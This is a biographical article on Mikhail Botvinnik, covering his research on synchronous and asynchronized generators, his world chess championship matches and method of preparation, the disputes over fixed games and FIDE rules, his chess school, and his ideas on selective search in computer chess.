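# Mikhail Botvinnik: Electrical Engineer, World Chess Champion and Computer Chess Pioneer

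## Training and research as an electrical engineer

Mikhail Moiseyevich Botvinnik (1911–1995) was a Soviet electrical engineer and chess grandmaster who held the world championship from 1948 to 1957, 1958 to 1960 and 1961 to 1963. He began studying electrical machines in Leningrad in 1929, and engineering remained his profession alongside chess. He had learned chess in 1923, at twelve, and competed until 1970. He also worked on a computer program meant to play like a master, an idea that goes back to a remark he made on Dutch television in 1958. The work became serious in 1963 and 1964 and occupied much of the rest of his life.

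### Leningrad

Electrical technology was the prestige subject of Soviet industrialisation, and places were scarce. Botvinnik recalled in his memoir, *Achieving the Aim* (1981), that the faculty he wanted at the Leningrad Polytechnic gave 95 per cent of its places to leavers from the workers' and peasants' schools, and everyone else competed by examination for the rest. He passed the examinations in 1928 but got no place, because Proletstud, which controlled admissions, favoured the children of industrial workers and engineers, and his parents were a dental technician and a dentist. After a chess official appealed, Leningrad University admitted him to its mathematics department instead.

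Chess also helped Botvinnik transfer to the Polytechnic's electromechanical department. In January 1929 he played for Leningrad in a student team championship in Moscow. The team's leader, Ivan Pushkin, was deputy chairman of Proletstud, and he arranged the transfer after the team won. Botvinnik started in February, had five months to cover a year's work, and failed one examination. Most of his fellow students were between 25 and 35, and only four in a group of thirty had come straight from school.

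Botvinnik wrote that in lectures he stopped following within five minutes and took out his pocket chess set. A reform that began in January 1930 abolished examinations and had students work in brigades of six or seven. It also split the Polytechnic into separate institutes, one for each department, so his place of study can appear under more than one name. He thought the lighter syllabus had done him good because it left him free to think about unfamiliar problems.

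In the summer of 1931 the students did their practical training at the Dnieper hydroelectric works. Botvinnik had to calculate a temporary transmission line on wooden poles, and in his calculations the poles kept falling over. One of his lecturers, a consultant on the site, told him to lower the tension of the wire, and the poles then stood.

According to some biographies, he graduated at the end of that summer. The memoir makes this very unlikely, because in the winter of 1932 two postgraduates were still supervising his calculations for a power system. By the end of 1933 he was a postgraduate himself. These dates suggest he graduated in 1932, though the exact date is uncertain.

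Those calculations took three months and produced nothing useful. Alexander Goriev, a leading Leningrad specialist in electrical power, saw at once that the basic formula was wrong. At the end of the 1920s, Goriev had derived a set of equations for the synchronous machine, a generator or motor whose rotor turns at exactly the speed set by the frequency of the grid. The American engineer Robert Park had published such equations earlier (less rigorously, in Botvinnik's opinion), and Soviet engineers called them the Park–Goriev equations. Botvinnik wrote that almost all his work in electrical engineering was connected with them.

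The difficulty they deal with is that a generator's rotor keeps moving past the fixed windings around it, the stator, so the magnetic coupling between the two changes all the time. Park and Goriev described everything from the rotor's point of view, along two perpendicular axes, *d* and *q*, that turn with it. Seen from there, an idealised machine has constant inductances. In one common form the stator equations are:

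u_d = dψ_d/dt − ωψ_q − r·i_d

u_q = dψ_q/dt + ωψ_d − r·i_q

Here *u* is voltage, *i* is current, *r* is the resistance of the winding, ω is the rotor's speed in electrical terms, and ψ is the magnetic flux linked with the winding. The derivative terms matter during sudden changes, such as a short circuit, and the terms with ω give the voltage due to rotation. Further equations cover the rotor's windings and mechanical motion. An engineer can use the full set to work out whether a generator will recover from a disturbance.

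Botvinnik's first dissertation dealt with making synchronous generators more stable by controlling their excitation, the direct current in the rotor winding that turns the rotor into an electromagnet. He began writing it in the autumn of 1936 and received the degree of Candidate of Sciences in June 1937. He typed it on an Underwood typewriter that Soviet embassy staff in London had bought for him with a chess prize. He sold the typewriter during the war, when the family was short of food.

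Candidate of Sciences was the lower of the two Soviet research degrees and corresponds roughly to a PhD. Doctor of Sciences, the higher degree, required substantial further research. *Dissertations Presented for Academic Degree of Doctor of Technical Sciences in USSR* (1954), a list the CIA translated from a Soviet journal, indicates that each author defended the dissertation before an institute's scientific council and that official opponents, usually three and mostly doctors themselves, examined it.

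### Perm and Moscow

Poor eyesight kept Botvinnik out of the army. He was evacuated to Perm in the Urals, where he ran the regional power system's high-voltage insulation laboratory, a post usually dated from 1941 to 1945. Insulation was not his main subject, and in Moscow he returned to work on generators. He earned his doctorate there, usually dated to 1951, with a dissertation on excitation control and the static stability of synchronous machines.

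Static stability means that a machine settles back after a small disturbance. For a simple generator with a cylindrical rotor, the power delivered is:

P = (E·U/x)·sin δ

*E* is the voltage that the excitation produces, *U* the voltage of the grid, *x* the reactance between them, and δ the angle by which the rotor leads the grid. If the turbine pushes a little harder, δ grows, the generator delivers more power, and the extra electrical load holds the rotor back. Past 90 degrees, sin δ falls, so with constant excitation a rotor that moves further ahead meets less resistance and accelerates out of step with the grid.

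An excitation regulator measures quantities at the generator and in the network and adjusts the rotor current. The "strong" regulators that Botvinnik's group developed also responded to how fast those quantities were changing. If *E* rises quickly enough as δ grows, it outweighs the fall in sin δ, and the generator can run stably at angles where it would otherwise drop out of step. This is valuable on long lines, which have a large *x* and so need a large angle to carry much power.

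The group's first system needed a remote measurement of the size and phase of the voltage at the far end of the line, and Botvinnik admitted that Soviet industry could not supply the equipment. He still maintained that the system could give better results than any other. Comparative tests were being prepared in the winter of 1953, and he later complained that the ministry had shut the system's designers out of the work.

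Biographies say Botvinnik joined a Moscow power research institute in 1956, but they give it different names, most of which refer to the same body. His 1957 papers appeared in the proceedings of TsNIEL, the power ministry's central research laboratory, and his 1959 papers in those of VNIIE, the All-Union Research Institute of Electric Power Engineering, which was TsNIEL renamed. His title also varies between senior researcher, head of laboratory and professor (an academic rank). Lokhanin (2022) writes in *On the Modelling of Synchronous and Asynchronized Electrical Machines* that systematic work on the new machines began at VNIIE under Botvinnik's direction, and that the institute set up a laboratory for them.

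During the 1960 title match, TIME reported that Botvinnik had helped design the turbines of a giant hydroelectric plant on the Volga. His dissertations, papers and patents all concern the electrical side of a power station, so "turbines" is probably the magazine's error, and his involvement in the Volga plant is unconfirmed.

His decorations are hard to divide between chess and engineering. He held five Soviet orders: two Badges of Honour and the Orders of the Red Banner of Labour, the October Revolution and Lenin. He received one Badge of Honour for chess, after the Nottingham tournament of 1936. Biographers often connect the second with his wartime work in the Urals, which is plausible. A ministry specialist mentioned a possible Stalin Prize for the regulator in 1953, but the prize does not appear among his awards.

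### A generator that can run off its fixed speed

Strong regulation makes a synchronous generator less likely to fall out of step. Around 1955, Botvinnik had his next idea, a machine whose rotor would not need to stay in step at all.

In a generator with two pairs of magnetic poles on a 50 Hz grid, the alternating currents in the stator produce a magnetic field that rotates at 60 × 50 ÷ 2 = 1,500 revolutions per minute (rpm). An ordinary rotor carries direct current, so its own field is fixed to the metal and turns with the rotor. The two fields exert a steady pull on each other only if they rotate at the same speed. If the rotor slows to 1,470 rpm, its poles slip past the stator's field once every second and are pulled forwards for half the time and backwards for the other half, so the steady transfer of power collapses.

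Engineers express the gap as slip, a fraction of the grid-set speed. Here it is (1,500 − 1,470) ÷ 1,500, or 2 per cent.

If the rotor is fed alternating current instead of direct current, through several windings in sequence, its field moves around the rotor. The current's frequency must equal the slip times the grid frequency. At 1,470 rpm the slip is 2 per cent, so the required frequency is 0.02 × 50 = 1 Hz. With two pole pairs, a 1 Hz current turns the field at 30 rpm relative to the rotor, which brings the field's total speed to 1,500 rpm and puts it back in step with the stator's field. At 1,530 rpm the slip is minus 2 per cent, and the control system reverses the order in which it feeds the windings, so that the field turns backwards at 30 rpm relative to the rotor. At exactly 1,500 rpm the required frequency is zero, so the rotor carries direct current and the machine behaves like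 any other synchronous generator.

Botvinnik called this an asynchronized synchronous machine. An ordinary induction (asynchronous) machine also runs with slip, but the grid induces its rotor currents, so the operator cannot set them freely. In Botvinnik's machine, a regulator sets the frequency, strength and phase of the rotor currents. Lokhanin explains that this allows separate control of the torque on the shaft and the voltage at the terminals. For this, the rotor needs identical windings on perpendicular axes, or an equivalent multiphase set, and a round core made of thin sheets.

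Lokhanin also explains the odd name. An ordinary synchronous machine's torque depends on the angle δ, while this machine's torque depends on the slip, as in an induction machine. One part of it is the natural induction torque, which grows with slip up to a critical slip of 1/(ω_s·σ·T), where ω_s is the angular speed set by the grid, σ a measure of magnetic leakage and T the time constant of the rotor windings. Beyond that slip, the speed becomes unstable. The regulator sets the other part to a₀ + a₁s, where *s* is the slip and the designer picks the two constants so that the rotor does not start to swing by itself.

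The asynchronized generator's practical advantage is greatest during a grid fault. A short circuit briefly removes most of the electrical load, so the rotor speeds up. An ordinary generator must pull the rotor back before the angle δ grows too large, but an asynchronized one can keep running at the new speed, within its working range. According to later calculations for machines of equal rating, an ordinary generator can survive a three-phase short circuit lasting up to about 0.2 seconds, and an asynchronized one up to about 1 second. Variable speed also benefits water turbines, because their most efficient speed changes with the height of the water behind the dam.

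The cost comes from the equipment that feeds the rotor. At 2 per cent slip, roughly 2 per cent of the power passes through this equipment, and running up to 10 per cent above or below the set speed requires a frequency converter rated at 10 to 20 per cent of the machine's rating. Such a converter is much cheaper than one that handles the generator's entire output, but in the 1950s it was still a formidable piece of equipment.

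Botvinnik set out the theory in a 70-page Russian book in 1960, published in English as *Asynchronized synchronous machines* (1964). He wrote a second book with his colleague Yuri Shakaryan, *Upravliaemaia mashina peremennogo toka* ("The Controlled Alternating-Current Machine", 1969).

### From the Iova station to Burshtyn and Japan

The first large machines were two generators for the Iova hydroelectric station in the far north-west of Russia. They were built in the late 1950s and entered service between 1964 and 1966. Sources rate them at either 50 MVA (total electrical capacity) or 40 MW (useful power). These figures can both be correct, since they agree at a power factor of 0.8, a common value for generators.

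Botvinnik described a set of equipment, evidently this one, whose regulator and "ionic" frequency converter (which used gas-discharge valves) were made by different firms. Once the equipment was assembled, none of its parts worked properly together, and the whole set had to be modernised. He again blamed the decision to leave out the people who understood the system as a unit. A much smaller machine of 400 kW followed at the Kislaya Guba tidal station, where the water level changes constantly. It could vary its speed by 30 per cent either way, and efficiency rose by 17 to 21 per cent.

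Which later machines count as asynchronized depends on how broadly the term is defined. The Burshtyn thermal power station in western Ukraine put two 200 MW asynchronized turbogenerators into service, one in 1985 and one in 1990. *Operating Features of Asynchronized Turbogenerators in Different Modes* (Pototsky and Shevchenko, 2017) describes each as having two rotor windings at right angles, which can be fed with currents at slip frequency so that the grid receives a constant frequency while the rotor's speed varies. The generators can also absorb large amounts of reactive power, the back-and-forth flow that sustains magnetic fields and affects grid voltage. Each runs as an ordinary synchronous generator if one winding is short-circuited, and as an induction generator at reduced load if both are.

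Lokhanin disagrees. He argues that the Burshtyn sets are synchronous machines with excitation on two axes, because their stability depends on the angle δ and their regulator rules out steady running with slip, which was Botvinnik's own criterion for calling a machine asynchronized. The engineers he criticises include Botvinnik's co-author Shakaryan, who counts such sets as asynchronized. Lokhanin's argument is more detailed and closer to the 1960 definition, so it seems safer to treat the Burshtyn sets as related to Botvinnik's machine than as copies of it.

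The same dispute applies to the later Russian machines. *Asynchronized turbogenerators and compensators for improving the electric power quality* (Pinchuk, Antonyuk and Roytgarts, 2009) presented air-cooled generators of 110 to 320 MW from the Electrosila works in St Petersburg. By 2015 there was enough operating history for Shakaryan and Sokur to publish *Experience in the development and operation of asynchronized turbogenerators and condensers* (2015). Lokhanin nevertheless writes that Russia never resumed production after Iova, a claim he can make only because he does not accept the newer designs as genuine.

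Engineers abroad applied the principle, usually under the name "doubly-fed machine", to pumped storage, where a station pumps water uphill when power is cheap and releases it to generate electricity when demand rises. Japan put an 85 MVA unit into service at Yagisawa in 1990 and two of 395 MVA at Ohkawachi in 1993. Germany followed at Goldisthal in 2003 and Slovenia at Avče in 2010. In a test at Ohkawachi, the operators called for a sudden increase of 32 MW from 128 MW. The generator delivered it almost at once by drawing energy from its spinning rotor, which slowed from 335.2 to 330.7 rpm while the water supply caught up. Pototsky and Shevchenko write that pumped-storage stations in 35 countries use such machines. That number looks far too high, since the large units known to be running in early 2013 were in only three countries. Many wind turbines also use doubly-fed generators.

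Engineers wanted to generate electricity at constant frequency from a shaft of varying speed before Botvinnik developed his machine. The CIA list includes a doctoral dissertation with a circuit for this purpose, which P. A. Sviridenko defended in Moscow in March 1946. One of its official opponents, D. A. Gorodsky, later published with Botvinnik. Botvinnik's group added a theory of how to regulate such a machine, and then the Iova generators, which Russian engineers count as the first of their kind in the world. Lokhanin reports that he and his VNIIE colleagues obtained patents in the United States, Britain, France and Japan for the machine and for strong regulation.

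Credit for the Burshtyn generators is more divided. Kiev Polytechnic Institute's *Synchronous-asynchronous turbine generators* traces them to research that I. M. Postnikov began in Kyiv in the 1970s, together with the Ukrainian academy's Institute of Electrodynamics and the Kharkiv factory that built them. Still, one element of their control system, a device that translates measurements between the grid's axes and the rotor's, first appeared in excitation regulators that Botvinnik and his colleagues described in 1957. The Japanese and German stations are harder to connect with him. A Japanese patent shows that the idea was on file there, but not that anyone built from it, and Botvinnik acknowledged that Siemens had independently developed some of the same refinements as his institute.

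## World championships, method of preparation and chess school

### From Soviet champion to world champion

Botvinnik first won the Soviet championship in 1931, while still a student, with 13½ points from 17 games (a win counts one point and a draw half). He played down the result because some of the pre-revolutionary masters did not take part. He won the title five more times between 1933 and 1952.

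In 1933 Botvinnik played a match against the Czech grandmaster Salo Flohr, a likely challenger to the world champion, Alexander Alekhine. Botvinnik recalled that players in Moscow, sure he would lose, tried to talk Nikolai Krylenko, the official in charge of Soviet chess, into holding a tournament instead. Krylenko answered that they had to know their real strength. Botvinnik was two games down after six games, but the match ended in a draw.

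Botvinnik shared first place with the former world champion José Raúl Capablanca at Nottingham in 1936 without losing a game, becoming the first Soviet master to win a tournament abroad. Max Euwe, then world champion, finished half a point behind them, and Alekhine finished a full point behind.

Alekhine took the title back from Euwe in 1937, and Botvinnik challenged him a year later. The Soviet government approved the match in January 1939, but the war prevented it. In March 1946 the British Chess Federation agreed to host the match and sent Alekhine a telegram. He died the next day, and Botvinnik never found out whether Alekhine had read the telegram.

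FIDE, the international chess federation, held a tournament in 1948 to fill the vacant world title. Five players met each other five times, first in The Hague and then in Moscow, and Botvinnik won by three points. He then played seven title matches in fifteen years, all in Moscow.

| Year | Opponent | Botvinnik's score | Wins, losses, draws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Smyslov, Keres, Reshevsky, Euwe (tournament) | 14 out of 20 | 10, 2, 8 | Won the vacant title |
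| 1951 | David Bronstein | 12–12 | 5, 5, 14 | Kept the title |
| 1954 | Vasily Smyslov | 12–12 | 7, 7, 10 | Kept the title |
| 1957 | Vasily Smyslov | 9½–12½ | 3, 6, 13 | Lost the title |
| 1958 | Vasily Smyslov (return match) | 12½–10½ | 7, 5, 11 | Regained the title |
| 1960 | Mikhail Tal | 8½–12½ | 2, 6, 13 | Lost the title |
| 1961 | Mikhail Tal (return match) | 13–8 | 10, 5, 6 | Regained the title |
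| 1963 | Tigran Petrosian | 9½–12½ | 2, 5, 15 | Lost the title |

### How the rules shaped the reigns

Botvinnik never won a title match as reigning champion. He drew two of his five defences and lost the other three, but won both of his matches as challenger. Over the seven matches he scored 77 points and his opponents 80.

He nevertheless held the title for about thirteen years. He won it in the 1948 tournament and held it for three years, then kept it for six more by drawing two matches, since the rules let a champion keep the title after a draw. The last four years came from winning return matches, which let a beaten champion play the new one again without qualifying.

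Under the original rules, which FIDE accepted in 1949, a beaten champion had no return match but could join the new champion and the next challenger in a three-player contest three years later. FIDE replaced this with the return match in 1956, and Botvinnik used it to regain the title from Smyslov and then from Tal. FIDE abolished return matches before the 1963 championship, so he had no rematch after losing to Petrosian. When a FIDE congress declined to restore them in 1965, he stayed out of the next championship cycle.

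Botvinnik's championship record makes him look weaker than he was. Before the war a champion could choose his challenger, but from 1948 the champion had to face the winner of a series of qualifying tournaments every three years. Botvinnik had designed much of this system. He also won the title late. Arpad Elo, who devised the rating system that FIDE later adopted, calculated that Botvinnik was the strongest player in the world from 1937 to 1954 and that he peaked in 1946.

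After winning the title, Botvinnik worked on his doctoral dissertation and played no competitive chess for three years. The grandmaster Yuri Averbakh believed that younger players caught up with him during the break. In his memoirs, partly translated by Spektrowski in *Yuri Averbakh remembers Mikhail Botvinnik*, Averbakh recalled that by the mid-1950s Botvinnik was calling himself only "the first among equals".

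By 1963 age was a problem too. Botvinnik was 51 and Petrosian nearly eighteen years younger. The score was 7–7 after fourteen games, but Botvinnik lost three of the next five. Anatoly Karpov, a later world champion, noted in his foreword to Botvinnik's posthumous book on the match, *Botvinnik – Petrosian* (2010), that Botvinnik came to think a player could manage only 16 to 18 games of a title match at full strength.

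### The method of preparation

Botvinnik traced his method of preparation to his match with Flohr. About 100 of Flohr's games had been published, and Botvinnik collected and classified them. He later called himself naive for thinking this was enough. He described the method in his book on the match, published about a month afterwards, and again five years later, when he had worked out the details.

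Botvinnik's preparation began with deep study of a narrow set of openings. He wanted middlegame positions that would keep recurring and that he would understand better than his opponent, rather than surprises that would work only once. For example, his early trainer Abram Model taught him the Winawer Variation of the French Defence when most players thought it inferior for Black. Botvinnik analysed it further and won many games with it.

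The drawback of a small opening repertoire is that opponents know what to expect. Bronstein opened the 1951 match by playing the Dutch Defence, one of Botvinnik's own favourite openings, against him. In 1954 Botvinnik thought Smyslov was suspiciously well prepared. According to *Botvinnik vs Smyslov Return Match 1957*, Botvinnik then played the 1957 and 1958 matches without a second, the assistant who normally helps a player analyse. He may have suspected a leak, but his small repertoire also made him easier to prepare against.

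Botvinnik also made a habit of publishing analysis of his own games. He first did so at fifteen, after a team match in Stockholm in 1926, and found that it forced him to be objective, because readers could expose his mistakes. Other players also learned from these notes. Winter's *Mikhail Botvinnik (1911-95)* quotes the grandmaster Alexander Belyavsky, who recommended Botvinnik's annotated games above all other books to anyone who wanted to become a grandmaster.

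He also trained for bad conditions. He tied for fifth in the 1940 Soviet championship and blamed the noise and smoke in the hall. Before the next big event, in 1941, he played training games against his friend Viacheslav Ragozin with the radio on, had Ragozin blow smoke at him, and slept in the same room without airing it out. He won the event by 2½ points.

Averbakh went through the same routine in the 1950s, when he played at least 25 training games against Botvinnik. He remembered a radio above the board announcing how much milk and how many potatoes the collective farms had produced, and his mind was numb after five hours of it. He came to believe the exercise worked by self-suggestion. If noise bothered Botvinnik in a real game, he could tell himself he had trained against it.

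In January 1957 Botvinnik and Averbakh played ten hard games as a final rehearsal for Botvinnik's match with Smyslov. Botvinnik led by three wins to two, with four draws and one game unfinished. Averbakh later wondered whether the effort had left Botvinnik too tired for the match, which he lost.

Botvinnik also prepared physically, exercising every day from his teens. At the Hastings tournament of 1934–35 he arrived two hours before the first round and finished in a tie for fifth. Emanuel Lasker, a former world champion, told him to allow ten days to acclimatise, which he did at Nottingham. In The Hague in 1948 he refused to stay at the other players' hotel and insisted on one within twenty minutes' walk of the hall.

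It seems fair to credit Botvinnik more with turning good habits into a system and publishing it than with inventing each part. FIDE's *Mikhail Botvinnik* quotes Vladimir Kramnik, another later world champion, calling him the first to treat sleep, daily routine and fitness as part of preparation. The grandmaster Andrew Soltis writes that earlier great players had only paid lip service to preparation. Botvinnik himself was more modest. When his nephew Igor was writing a thesis on the subject in the 1980s, Botvinnik referred him to a 1937 article in which Alekhine described getting ready for his return match with Euwe.

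### The 1961 return match with Tal

Tal was 23 when he took the title in 1960. He sacrificed pieces for attacks that opponents could not refute at the board, and some people claimed that he hypnotised them. Botvinnik thought this was nonsense. He thought Tal's style was one-sided and that anyone who understood it could exploit it.

Botvinnik had a year to prepare for his rematch with Tal. His former second, Grigory Goldberg, answered his invitation with nine pages of conditions for any hope of revenge, all of which Botvinnik considered impossible to meet. Semyon Furman became his openings consultant instead, and the two played training games. The plan was to avoid open, tactical positions and aim for blocked positions and endgames, where Tal was less confident.

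In the 1961 rematch, Botvinnik led Tal 7½–3½ after eleven games and won with three games to spare. Like their 1960 match, it lasted 21 games. Tal's wins fell only from six to five, while Botvinnik's rose from two to ten and the number of draws fell from thirteen to six.

Tal's health complicates the explanation. He had chronic kidney disease, and Averbakh said in 2002 that doctors in Riga had advised him to postpone the match. According to Averbakh, Botvinnik would agree to a postponement only if doctors in Moscow certified Tal unfit, and Tal decided to play because he expected to win anyway. Commentators in 1961, who did not know about the illness, mostly credited Botvinnik's strategy.

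Botvinnik's preparation probably explains the kind of positions that arose, since an opponent's illness does not determine the openings. It is harder to say whether preparation also explains why Tal handled them so badly, because a sick player tires in long endgames. Smyslov also said that he had been in poor health during the 1958 return match. Still, both of Botvinnik's match victories came when he had a year to study an opponent he had just played more than twenty times, which was ideal for his method.

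### Disputed results and rules

Paul Keres, an Estonian whose country the Soviet Union had annexed in 1940, lost his first four games to Botvinnik in the 1948 tournament. He won the fifth, after Botvinnik had secured the title. Many people have suspected that Soviet officials made him lose.

The most direct evidence is a remark Keres made to the chess historian Kenneth Whyld, which appears in *The Death of Alekhine and the Rebirth of FIDE, 1948*. Keres said that nobody had ordered him to lose games and that he had not tried to. But he said he had received "a broader instruction" that if Botvinnik failed to become champion, it must not be Keres's fault. An article in Standpoint goes further, claiming that the KGB warned Keres of trouble for himself and his family.

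In a 1991 interview, Botvinnik said that during the Moscow half Stalin had proposed having the other Soviet players lose to him on purpose. Botvinnik said he refused. According to *Soviet Cheating in FIDE Competition*, Genna Sosonko, one of the interviewers, thought Stalin's involvement was at most an outside possibility and pointed out that Botvinnik tended to see plots everywhere. Even if true, the story would not explain all the losses, because Keres had already lost twice in The Hague.

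Officials were capable of such a proposal. Botvinnik wrote that in 1935 Krylenko offered to have an opponent lose to him in the last round in Moscow, and that he refused, threatening to give away a piece and resign. The evidence for both refusals is his own account.

If all four games had been draws, Keres would have finished with 12½ points and Botvinnik with 12. But if all of Keres's games are left out, Botvinnik still comes first, with 10 points from 15 to Smyslov's 9. According to the publisher New In Chess, Keres himself wrote that Botvinnik had clearly played best, though he could hardly have written otherwise in a Soviet book.

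Taylor Kingston, a historian who reviewed the evidence, concluded that officials gave Keres strong hints, that Botvinnik learned of them midway and protested, and that Keres probably did not lose deliberately. This fits what Keres told Whyld and is the most convincing account so far. The Estonian essay *Mida me ei tea Paul Keresest 1938–1948?* ("What do we not know about Paul Keres?") even suggests that Botvinnik let Keres win the last game, since he no longer needed the point.

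The case that Bronstein was pressured is weaker. With two games left in 1951 he led by a point, and a win or two draws would have made him champion. He lost the 23rd game and drew the last, so Botvinnik kept the title. Decades later Bronstein hinted that officials had pressed him not to win.

Botvinnik's notes to the 23rd game suggest that he did not expect Bronstein to lose deliberately. After the first session Botvinnik had to seal his next move in an envelope, and he chose an inferior one. He then had palpitations while analysing the position overnight. Bronstein could probably have saved the game with a knight retreat, but he played a more natural king move. Bronstein had also lost level endgames earlier in the match, including one in the sixth game that was a simple draw. He could still have been under pressure that Botvinnik knew nothing about, but ordinary mistakes are enough to explain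 the result.

The quarrel over the rules concerns two decisions of FIDE's 1956 congress in Moscow, each of which writers have called the "Botvinnik rule". One introduced the return match, and the other limited how many players from one country could enter the Candidates tournament, the last stage of qualifying, where six of the ten players that year had been Soviet. Averbakh argued that the two decisions were a deal. FIDE's president, Folke Rogard, liked to balance each concession to the Soviet Union with one to the West. Both decisions suited Botvinnik, who got a second chance if he lost and would have fewer strong compatriots competing to challenge him.

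Botvinnik's public reason for the limit was that interest in chess would fall elsewhere if nearly all the candidates came from one country. That was a reasonable concern, and foreign players had long feared that Soviet players would collude. Rogard had his own objection to the old three-player contest, which Garry Kasparov mentions in a passage that *Notes on the World Championship 'Return Match'* (2007) reproduces: two of the players might come to an agreement. But Kasparov also points out that Botvinnik had opposed return matches in the 1940s, arguing that they would upset the three-year cycle, and that Botvinnik's friend Ragozin was a vice-president of FIDE in 1956.

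Averbakh was not a neutral witness, because the limit counted against him at the 1958 qualifying tournament in Portorož, where the four Soviet players competed for two places, later raised to three. He then joined a petition against the limit. Botvinnik spoke against the petition and said that he had developed the rules in the Soviet Union's best interests. There is good evidence that Botvinnik influenced the rules, and the 1956 changes helped him. Averbakh's claim that he wanted them for this reason is plausible, but it is an inference.

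### The chess school

Botvinnik began teaching groups of talented children in 1963. The school's pupils were already among the strongest juniors in the country. They came for short sessions and worked at home in between. They showed their own games for criticism, and each received homework on what he needed to improve.

Karpov was one of the school's first pupils. In the spring of 1963, when he was nearly twelve and already a candidate master (the rank below master), he attended a session outside Moscow and went to watch Botvinnik's match with Petrosian. Botvinnik said of him, "The boy doesn't have a clue about chess." Karpov became world champion in 1975. He remembered the school fondly and thought that the homework in particular had made him a much better player.

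Kasparov arrived at the school in 1973, aged ten, on the recommendation of the trainer Alexander Nikitin. This time Botvinnik saw the talent at once and said that the future of chess lay in the boy's hands. He complained mainly that Kasparov moved first and thought afterwards, and warned that the boy would end up like Mark Taimanov or Bent Larsen, two grandmasters with the same fault. Kasparov learned from him to research openings as a long-term project, and later wrote of him almost as a father.

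In 1984, when Karpov and Kasparov were about to play for the title, Botvinnik still held very different opinions of them. He told an interviewer that Karpov exploited other people's ideas and that Kasparov's games were the only ones he still played through. Winter, who reprinted the remarks, called the interview "a supreme example of high bitchery".

Kramnik joined the school in the late 1980s, when Botvinnik was in his late seventies and Kasparov was helping to run it. Kramnik admired how Botvinnik had made the most of his gifts, and said that Botvinnik had the career of a genius although he was not one.

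The school taught three future world champions, but it selected children who were likely to succeed anyway and saw them for only a few weeks a year. Their regular trainers did most of the teaching. The school probably contributed a way of working, above all the analysis of one's own games, which some pupils also learned elsewhere. Karpov, for example, trained for most of his rise with Furman, who had prepared Botvinnik's openings for the 1961 and 1963 matches.

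## How Botvinnik thought a computer should play chess

### Full-width and selective search

A chess program tries a move, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies. Programmers call the resulting set of move sequences a search tree. The tree's branching factor is the average number of moves examined at each point, and its depth is counted in half-moves, or single moves by one player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead produces roughly 1.5 million sequences (35 × 35 × 35 × 35).

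In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed why no program could calculate to the end of the game. He assumed 30 legal moves in each position, which gives about a thousand possibilities after one move by each side and about 10¹²⁰ over a 40-move game. A program therefore has to stop early and estimate which side is better. Shannon's sample formula gave nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move.

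The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side picks its best move, a procedure called minimax. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6 for White, so White chooses the first.

Shannon's "type A" strategy, a full-width or brute-force search, examines every legal move down to a set depth. His "type B" strategy, a selective search, examines only plausible moves but follows them further, until the position has calmed down. Brudno (2000), in *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess*, estimates that a person would consider about five moves in an average middlegame position. With five moves per position instead of 35, the same 1.5 million sequences reach a depth of almost nine half-moves.

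In the 1960s full-width programs began using a shortcut called alpha–beta pruning. Once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can skip the other replies, because they cannot make the move any better. It still chooses the same move as plain minimax would, and in the best case it can search about twice as deep.

### Botvinnik's turn to programming

After the 1958 chess Olympiad in Munich, Botvinnik travelled home through the Netherlands, where Euwe invited him to appear on a television programme about computers. Euwe asked whether a computer would one day play chess well, and Botvinnik said yes. The Chessprogramming wiki suggests that the two men discussed selective search, but Botvinnik recalled only the question and his answer, which he attributed to intuition.

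Botvinnik lectured on "Men and Machines at the Chessboard" at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1960. An article with the same title appeared in a Soviet chess magazine in 1961, and *The Soviet Review* published *Men and Machines at the Chessboard* (Botvinnik, 1961) in English that year. He did not yet have an algorithm. He began looking for one in earnest after losing the world title in 1963, and felt a couple of times that the effort would kill him. Then he started writing his thoughts down, and in February 1964 he began to see the solution.

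Meanwhile a group at Moscow's Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) had written a full-width program. It played a four-game match by telegraph against a selective program from Stanford University, starting on 22 November 1966. Stanford's program considered four moves at the first half-move, three at the second, two at each of the third and fourth, and one at each of the next four, which makes only 48 sequences of eight half-moves.

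ITEP's program won 3–1. It drew both games in which it looked three half-moves ahead and won both in which it looked five ahead. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, it won by exploiting tactical oversights caused by flaws in how Stanford's program picked plausible moves. In the third game, for example, Stanford's program took a pawn with its rook on move 17 and was checkmated two moves later. Botvinnik blamed the program's rule for rejecting moves, which he said "threw out the baby with the bath water", and he continued to believe in selective search.

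Botvinnik advised the winning side. A Computer History Museum caption quoted in the wiki describes him as a consultant to the ITEP programmers and later to the team behind Kaissa, the successor to the ITEP program. Kaissa won the first computer world championship in 1974. It is unclear how much he contributed. *Programming a computer to play chess* (Adel'son-Vel'skii, Arlazarov and colleagues, 1970) describes the ITEP programs of 1961–1966, and Botvinnik is not among its five authors. One of the five, Alexander Bitman, was the group's own chess master. The ITEP program and Kaissa also both relied on the kind of search that Botvinnik wanted to replace.

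In 1966 Botvinnik presented his ideas at the Central Chess Club in Moscow. Georgy Adelson-Velsky of the ITEP group was sceptical, but Vladimir Butenko, a young programmer from Novosibirsk, liked the algorithm and began to program part of it. Botvinnik published the method as a book, *Algoritm igry v shakhmaty* ("The Algorithm of Chess"), in 1968. The English edition, *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning*, is dated 1970, although Botvinnik remembered the year as 1971.

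### What he forecast

Botvinnik gave no date in his answer to Euwe. Other grandmasters in Moscow did discuss the year 2000. *Edward Winter's Chess Explorations (98)* reprints a 1963 report that Smyslov, Bronstein and a third grandmaster had debated on television whether the world champion in that year would be a man or a machine.

His later forecasts were mostly about method. In the preface to the 1978 Russian edition of his next book, he predicted that programs would increasingly imitate people. *Computers in Chess* (Botvinnik, 1984) added a preface, dated June 1982, that discussed Belle, a special-purpose chess computer built by the American engineer Ken Thompson. Belle was the computer world champion and had reached national master level, but Botvinnik wrote that its brute-force method was "hardly capable of further progress". If his own program failed, he expected somebody to find another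 method, and he was sure that the problem would be solved, though he did not say when.

Botvinnik correctly predicted that computers would play chess well, but he was wrong about how they would do it. Deep Thought, which examined about 700,000 positions a second, had beaten several grandmasters by 1989. Its successor, Deep Blue, examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

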